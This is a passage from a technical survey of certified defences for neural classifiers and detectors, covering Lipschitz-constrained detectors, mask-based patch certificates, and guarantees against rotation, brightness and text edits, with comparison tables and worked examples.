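The table gives results on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes of object, and KITTI, a set of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The score is mAP@50, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. Lébé and colleagues used six attacks, variously designed to erase objects, invent them, change their labels or move their boxes.

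| Test set and L2 limit | Detector | Clean score | Lowest and highest score under the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0 to 2.6 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.0 to 40.0 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 to 52.0 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9 to 34.8 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 to 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 to 76.4 |

On Pascal VOC, LipSSD is much more robust than SSD but scores 22 points lower on clean images. One reason may be that LipSSD can't start from weights already trained on a larger dataset, because those weights aren't orthogonal. On KITTI, the constraint lowers the score by only 3 points, and SLipSSD matches the ordinary detector. Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but running it takes no longer.

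On Pascal VOC, with a larger L2 limit of 5, adversarial training helped more than the constraint. An adversarially trained SSD had almost the same clean score as SLipSSD without adversarial training (64.1 and 65.1) and did better against all six attacks. Combining the two methods gave the gain mentioned in the previous section, of up to 15 points on unfamiliar attacks. But the combination had a lower clean score (61.2) than the adversarially trained SSD and scored 1.4 and 3.6 points lower on the two attacks used in training.

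These results aren't evidence about patches, because all the attacks were digital and had an L2 limit. On the 300-by-300 images from Pascal VOC, a limit of 3 allows a change of about 1.5 grey levels in every value. A patch that covers 5% of such an image and changes its values by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale has an L2 size of 58, about 19 times the limit.

LipSSD doesn't provide certificates either. The margin theorem applies to choosing among a fixed set of classes, but a detector outputs a varying number of boxes and then discards those that overlap too much. A certificate would have to cover the boxes' classes, their positions and which boxes are kept.

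### Certified defences against patches

*PatchCleanser* (2021) presents a defence that can prove robustness to patches without a Lipschitz bound. The defence works with any image classifier. It hides parts of the image with masks, which overlap so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever the patch is.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels to protect a 32-by-32 image against any 5-by-5 patch. The defence certifies a clean image if the classifier gives the correct label under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, which takes 36 + 630 = 666 checks.

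To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image. The defence first applies each mask on its own. One of them, mask A, hides the patch, so the result is identical to the clean image under mask A, and the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, that label must therefore be correct.

Under another mask, B, the patch may remain visible and cause a wrong label. The defence then tests each label that disagrees with the majority by adding every possible second mask. The correct label under A never changes, because A already hides the patch. A wrong label under B changes to the correct one when A is added, because A hides the patch. The defence returns a disagreeing label that never changes, or the majority label if there is none. It therefore gives the correct answer even if the patch fools the classifier under most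 of the masks.

Derandomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, instead takes a vote over small parts of the image. In one version, the classifier sees one vertical band at a time. If a 32-pixel-wide image has 32 overlapping bands, each 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 8 of them. Each altered vote reduces the winner's lead by at most 2, so the patch can't overturn a lead of more than 16 votes. Unlike ordinary randomised smoothing, this method counts every band rather than a random sample, so its guarantee is certain.

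Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *CertMask*. Certified accuracy here means accuracy guaranteed against every patch of the stated size, rather than against every perturbation in an L_p ball.

| Defence | ImageNet, 2% patch: clean | ImageNet, 2% patch: certified | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch: clean | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
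| PatchCleanser with a ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% | 97.8% | 78.8% |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |

PatchCleanser loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy compared with the same networks without a defence. Its masks leave most of the image visible, while derandomised smoothing has to classify from small pieces. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to multi-label images, describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images.

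CertMask reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a single round of masks, but its voting rule seems to leave a gap. Exactly six masks hide any given patch. If the predictions disagree, the rule returns a class that gets exactly six votes, or the majority class if no class does. An attacker could design a patch that produces the correct label under one of the masks that don't hide it and the same wrong label under the rest. The correct class would then get seven votes, and the rule would return the wrong majority class. Unless a further argument rules this out, the 75.5% isn't a proven minimum.

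### Why these guarantees rest on location

PatchCleanser's proof allows a patch to change its pixels by any amount, but requires the pixels outside it to stay the same. It gives no guarantee if every pixel changes by one grey level, because no mask can hide that. It also doesn't cover several stickers spread across a sign, like those on the stop sign in 2017, unless one mask can hide them all. A Lipschitz bound, by contrast, depends on the size of the change, wherever it occurs.

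Mangal and colleagues report the objection that the L_p threat model is too weak, because real attackers needn't keep their changes small, and too strong, because it assumes they can control the entire input. They reply that L_p robustness is a minimum requirement for using a model safely where security is critical. That is reasonable if attackers can alter the image file. But PatchCleanser can certify an ordinary network against patches, so protection against patches doesn't require L_p robustness.

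Masking works less well when a small part of the image determines the label. Saxena and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs, using patches that covered 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, it certified only 4.8% of images, because a mask over the middle of a speed limit sign can hide the number. Training the network on images with pairs of masks raised this to 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Accuracy against actual patches was 85.7%, but the researchers had designed these to fool the undefended network. The patches were also digital, so the defence still needs testing with printed stickers.

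A user also can't learn from a clean image's certificate whether a new photograph already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier masking defences can't certify an image once a patch has changed the classifier's label, even if they return the correct label. They require the predictions with and without masks to agree, but the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the predictions differ. MRCert avoids this problem by using up to four masks at once. On ImageNet, it reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1% for images that already contain a patch 16 pixels wide.

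It should be possible to combine masks with a Lipschitz network, because hiding the same part of two images can't increase the distance between them. If a Lipschitz network classifies all 666 masked versions of an image correctly, each with a certified radius of at least 0.1, PatchCleanser's guarantee will also hold after any L2 change smaller than 0.1. This would cover a patch of any content together with a slight change to the rest of the image. No results for this combination seem to exist, and the certified accuracy could be low because the network would need a large enough margin on every masked version.

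## Can guarantees cover changes other than L_p perturbations?

Guarantees can cover rotations, brightness changes and edits to text, provided the change has a mathematical description. Most methods describe the change with a few parameters, such as a rotation angle, and prove that the prediction stays the same for every value in an interval. Others keep the Lipschitz argument but replace the L_p distance with a distance that suits the data better.

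Checking a list of rotation angles proves nothing about the angles in between. Shifts by whole pixels are easier to verify because there are only finitely many. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) checked every such shift of an image in less than 1.5 seconds on small networks.

### An example with brightness

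Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier labels it "edge" if the second pixel exceeds the first by more than 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so an attacker has to reduce it by 0.2 to change the label. The difference changes by at most √2 per unit of L2 distance, so the certified radius is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141. Brightening both pixels by b moves the image an L2 distance of √2 · b, so the L2 certificate covers brightness changes only up to 0.1.

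But brightening both pixels equally doesn't change the difference between them until one of them reaches 1. The second pixel reaches 1 at b = 0.3 and stays there, so the difference becomes 0.8 − b, and the label changes at b = 0.5. If we darken the image instead, the first pixel reaches 0 at b = −0.2, and the label changes at b = −0.4. The label is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for every b between −0.4 and 0.5.

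This interval is much wider than the one from the L2 certificate because it covers fewer kinds of change. It gives no protection against an attacker who brightens one pixel and darkens the other.

### Putting the transformation in front of the network

Mohapatra and colleagues' method, Semantify-NN, turns the transformation into extra layers at the start of the network. For a pixel x, a brightness change b and a contrast change c, the layer computes

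ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1).

The second term keeps the result from exceeding 1. With x = 0.7, b = 0.4 and c = 0, the formula gives 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. The image is now a fixed part of the network, whose inputs are b and c. An ordinary L_p verifier can then check a range of b and c values as if it were a small L_p ball.

A cruder method would calculate the range of each pixel and verify all combinations of values in those ranges. In the two-pixel example, these combinations include images where one pixel rises while the other falls, so the method certifies brightness changes only up to 0.1. The extra layers keep both pixels dependent on the same b.

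Mohapatra and colleagues measured the difference for lightness, also on a scale from 0 to 1, with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With separate pixel ranges, the average certified change was 0.001 to 0.002. The extra layers raised this to 0.080, and splitting the interval into smaller pieces raised it to 0.273. A grid search found successful attacks at an average change of 0.303, so the certified average had little room to improve. These averages come from 200 images with randomly chosen target classes.

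Rotation is harder because a pixel's value can rise and fall sharply within a small range of angles. Many verifiers also can't check only the rotated images, which form a curved set. When they certify several of these images together, the proof must also cover every blend of them. A blend of an upright 1 and the same 1 turned by 90° is a cross, which a good classifier shouldn't label as a 1. The verifier therefore has to check many small ranges of angles separately.

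For a small network trained on German traffic signs, Semantify-NN certified an average rotation of 0.04° without splitting the range of angles. Splitting it into half-degree pieces, each subdivided 100 times, raised the average to 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which a grid search found an attack. The gap was much wider on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, with 10.7° certified and an attack at 30.8°.

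### Bounding each pixel with straight lines

Approximating each step of a rotation separately loses precision at every step. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), instead treats the whole transformation as one function of its parameters. For each pixel, it finds a straight line that stays below the pixel's value as the angle changes and another that stays above it.

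Their example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit through rotations of 0 to 45 degrees. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel has values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The lower line is found in three steps:

1. A linear program finds the line that fits most closely below these five points, 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle.
2. The pixel's value could still dip below the line between the sampled angles. DeepG limits this using a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the pixel's value and the line. If the gap changes by at most K per radian, its value anywhere in a range of width w is within K · w/2 of its value at the midpoint. By dividing the range repeatedly, DeepG shows that the pixel never falls more than about 0.10 below the line.
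3. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle.

Bound propagation, described in the section on certificates, then carries these lines through the network. The Lipschitz constant here is that of the image transformation rather than the network, so the method also works on networks with no Lipschitz constraint.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, sped up DeepG by replacing its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can calculate for all pixels at once. For example, the best lower line must touch at least one sampled point, so their method, Super-DeepG, tries each point in turn. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, both methods certified 65% of images, but DeepG took about 40 minutes per image and Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, since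 DeepG can't use a graphics processor.

FGV, a fast method, loses precision because it approximates each operation separately instead of treating them as a single function. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it never certified more than 23% of images, even when it split the 20-degree range into ten million pieces. However, it matched Super-DeepG on networks trained specifically for FGV.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) gets tighter bounds by using several line segments instead of one line. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into 6-degree pieces, it certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. Super-DeepG certified 98% with 1-degree pieces and was still much faster, so splitting the range more finely seems to be the better use of computation.

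### Voting over rotated copies

Randomised smoothing can also work with parameters. Instead of adding noise to the pixels, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotate the image by random angles and take a majority vote. For an ideal rotation, the usual formula then gives the certified radius in degrees. If the angles have a standard deviation of 30° and the top two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is

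(30°/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 38°.

The formula requires that rotating by 10° and then by 20° gives exactly the same image as rotating by 30°. This fails on a pixel grid because each rotation estimates values between pixels, which blurs the image slightly. Fischer and colleagues treat the difference between the two images as an L2 perturbation and add a second layer of smoothing, with ordinary pixel noise, to account for it.

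They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50% of test images on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with ten classes. Certification took about 100 seconds per image. To save computation, they estimated the blurring error from ten random angles per image rather than finding its maximum. The certificate therefore formally holds only against random rotations, not against an attacker who searches for the worst one. On full ImageNet, the same settings certified only 6% of images.

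The blurring causes another difficulty when the network is in use. If an L2 certificate at an altered image has a radius larger than the alteration, it also covers the original, because distance is the same in both directions. But rotating an image back doesn't restore the original. Most rotation certificates therefore predict how often a classifier will withstand attack on similar images, but can't confirm that a particular rotated image kept its label. Fischer and colleagues also have versions that can, one of which certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits had kept their original, correct label.

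### Covering a range of angles with L2 balls

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) separates transformations that combine exactly from those that don't. Two changes in brightness, for example, equal a single larger or smaller change, so smoothing over the brightness parameter is enough for a guarantee. The same is true of contrast, Gaussian blur and shifts by whole pixels.

L2 certificates can also be used to cover rotation and scaling. For rotation, one method rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and certifies an L2 ball around each result. A Lipschitz constant for the rotation bounds how far the image can move in L2 distance between neighbouring angles. If the balls are large enough to cover these gaps and all have the same label, the certificate covers every angle in the range. On CIFAR-10, calculating the gaps for 556 angles took less than two seconds per image.

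The same argument should work for a Lipschitz-constrained network. In the CIFAR-10 image described earlier, with a black left half and a white right half, moving the edge by one pixel changes the image by an L2 distance of 9.8, and smaller shifts change it in proportion. A certified radius of 0.141 therefore covers a shift of 0.014 pixels in either direction, and about 35 balls of that radius cover a shift of one pixel. A Lipschitz network would need one run for each ball, while smoothing can need up to 10,000 runs for each. Nobody seems to have published results for Lipschitz networks used this way.

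The table lists some of the strongest results. Each score is the share of test images that the method classified correctly and certified over the whole range.

| Method | Test set | Change | Certified | Confidence in each certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-DeepG | MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 98% | certain |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 65% | certain |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | rotation up to 5° | 18% | certain |
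| Fischer and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | rotation up to 30° | 50% | 99%, random rotations only |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| TSS | ImageNet | rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| TSS | ImageNet | brightness up to 40% | 70.0% | 99.9% |
| General Lipschitz | ImageNet | shift up to 56 pixels each way | 49% | 99.9% |

TSS greatly improves robustness to brightness changes on ImageNet. An attack that changed brightness by up to 40% reduced an undefended network to 18.4% accuracy, while TSS guarantees 70.0%. Under rotation attacks, the undefended network had 37.0% accuracy and TSS had 37.8%, so TSS provided a proof but hardly any extra measured robustness. Under scaling, the undefended network did better than TSS, with 49.8% accuracy compared with 36.4%.

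### Several changes at once

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023), the last method in the table, was designed for combinations of changes. It smooths the classifier over the transformation's parameters, such as brightness or shift, and calculates how fast the probability of the correct class can fall as those parameters change. This gives a Lipschitz bound in the parameters rather than in pixels, and the bound can differ across their range. Adding up the possible falls along a path from the original image shows whether that probability stays above one half.

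For brightness changes of up to 0.2 combined with shifts of up to 56 pixels, Korzh and colleagues certified 46% of ImageNet images, compared with 2% for TSS. The comparison may be unfair to TSS, because they report 28% for it on shifts alone, while Li, Rimanic and colleagues had reported 50.0% for a larger range of shifts.

The method did poorly on other combinations. Adding contrast changes to brightness changes and shifts of up to 15 pixels reduced the share of images the method could certify to 6%. Smoothing over so many changes often left the correct class with less than half the votes, and the method can't certify those images. The method also excludes rotation, and it estimates its bounds numerically, so they carry small errors.

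Camera movement has up to six parameters, three for position and three for direction. A single photograph isn't enough to show the scene from a new position, because objects hide what is behind them. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022) therefore uses a 3D point cloud of the scene and smooths over camera movements. *COMMIT* (2024) applies smoothing to object detectors that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It certifies these detectors against rotations and shifts in simulated driving scenes.

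### Changing the distance

The margin theorem doesn't depend on images or on an L_p distance, as Brau and colleagues point out. If a classifier's scores change by at most a fixed amount per unit of some other distance, dividing the margin by that amount gives a certified radius in that distance. One then needs a distance that reflects meaning and a network whose Lipschitz constant one can bound in that distance.

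Perceptual metrics are neural networks that estimate how similar two images look to people. They turn each image into a list of features and compare the lists. Small adversarial changes can fool them too, so in 2023 Ghazanfari and colleagues built a metric called LipSim from a 1-Lipschitz network.

As a simplified example, let f be a 1-Lipschitz network, and let the distance between two images be ‖f(x) − f(y)‖. Suppose a reference photograph is 0.4 from image A and 0.7 from image B. Changing the reference's pixels by an L2 distance of δ changes each of these distances by at most δ, so A stays closer than B as long as δ is below 0.15. This certificate still covers only an L2 ball in pixel space. It guarantees that small changes to the reference won't alter which image is closer, but it doesn't certify a classifier for all images that look alike.

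A 1-Lipschitz classifier built on top of the features would give the stronger guarantee. Its certificate would cover every image whose features are close enough, including a rotated copy if f gives it similar features. But it would also cover changes that f wrongly ignores. If f ignored ten coordinates, as the classifier did in the earlier example of two spheres, some points on the inner sphere would have the same features as points on the outer one, and the certificate would guarantee a wrong label.

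L_p distances make little sense for text, because inserting one letter moves all the later ones. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, so "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and others that extends this distance to bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a text classifier. A single run of the classifier then certifies how many edits cannot change its label. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and each edit can reduce it by at most 1, no two edits can change the label.

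Edits come in whole numbers, so a loose bound can leave a certificate that doesn't cover even one edit. That would happen in this example if the bound were three times as large. Edit distance, like L_p distance, also may not reflect changes in meaning. Replacing "now" with "not" is a single edit but can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The Lipschitz argument also becomes loose when a pixel bound is converted into a bound for a transformation. For a brightness change, the pixel bound must hold even for a network that is most sensitive to exactly that change, so it is loose if the actual network mostly ignores brightness. Semantify-NN and smoothing over the transformation's parameters avoid this by considering only the changes that the transformation can make.

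### Is certifying L_p robustness worthwhile?

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers needn't keep their changes small. Mangal and colleagues reply that L_p robustness is a minimum requirement and a base for other guarantees. They also argue that nobody can formally specify semantic similarity in general, so there is no guarantee against every change that keeps the meaning.

The methods in this section partly support the claim that L_p robustness is a base for other guarantees. TSS covers a range of angles with L2 balls, Fischer and colleagues use L2 smoothing to handle blurring, and Semantify-NN runs L_p verifiers on the transformation's parameters. But they mostly reuse the mathematics of L_p robustness. A network with large L2 radii isn't automatically robust to rotation, and DeepG can certify a network without any L2 certificate. Mangal and colleagues cite findings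 that L_p robustness can improve other kinds of robustness, but the results on rotations and shifts in an earlier section were mixed.

Their argument about semantic similarity is stronger. One could use a second network to judge whether two images have the same meaning, but an attacker might fool both that network and the classifier. LipSim addresses only part of this objection. Its Lipschitz bound limits how much a small L2 change can alter its judgement, but an attacker who can make large changes can still look for images with different meanings and similar features.

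A change such as a rotation of up to 30 degrees is easy to specify. But Gilmer and colleagues' objection applies to certificates for these changes too, because an attacker can choose a change the certificate doesn't cover. A certificate for rotation and brightness gives no guarantee against fog or a sticker, and combinations become harder to certify as more changes are added. Li, Rimanic and colleagues report that their networks also did better in tests on corruptions they hadn't been designed for, but their certificates don't cover those corruptions.

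Certified transformations are more convincing when the danger is ordinary variation rather than an attacker. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues want to verify networks that find the runway for landing aircraft. Engineers can estimate how far the camera image might tilt during a normal approach and certify that range, whereas an L_p radius has no such physical meaning. Super-DeepG can't yet verify these networks, because it certifies classifiers and finding a runway requires an object detector.
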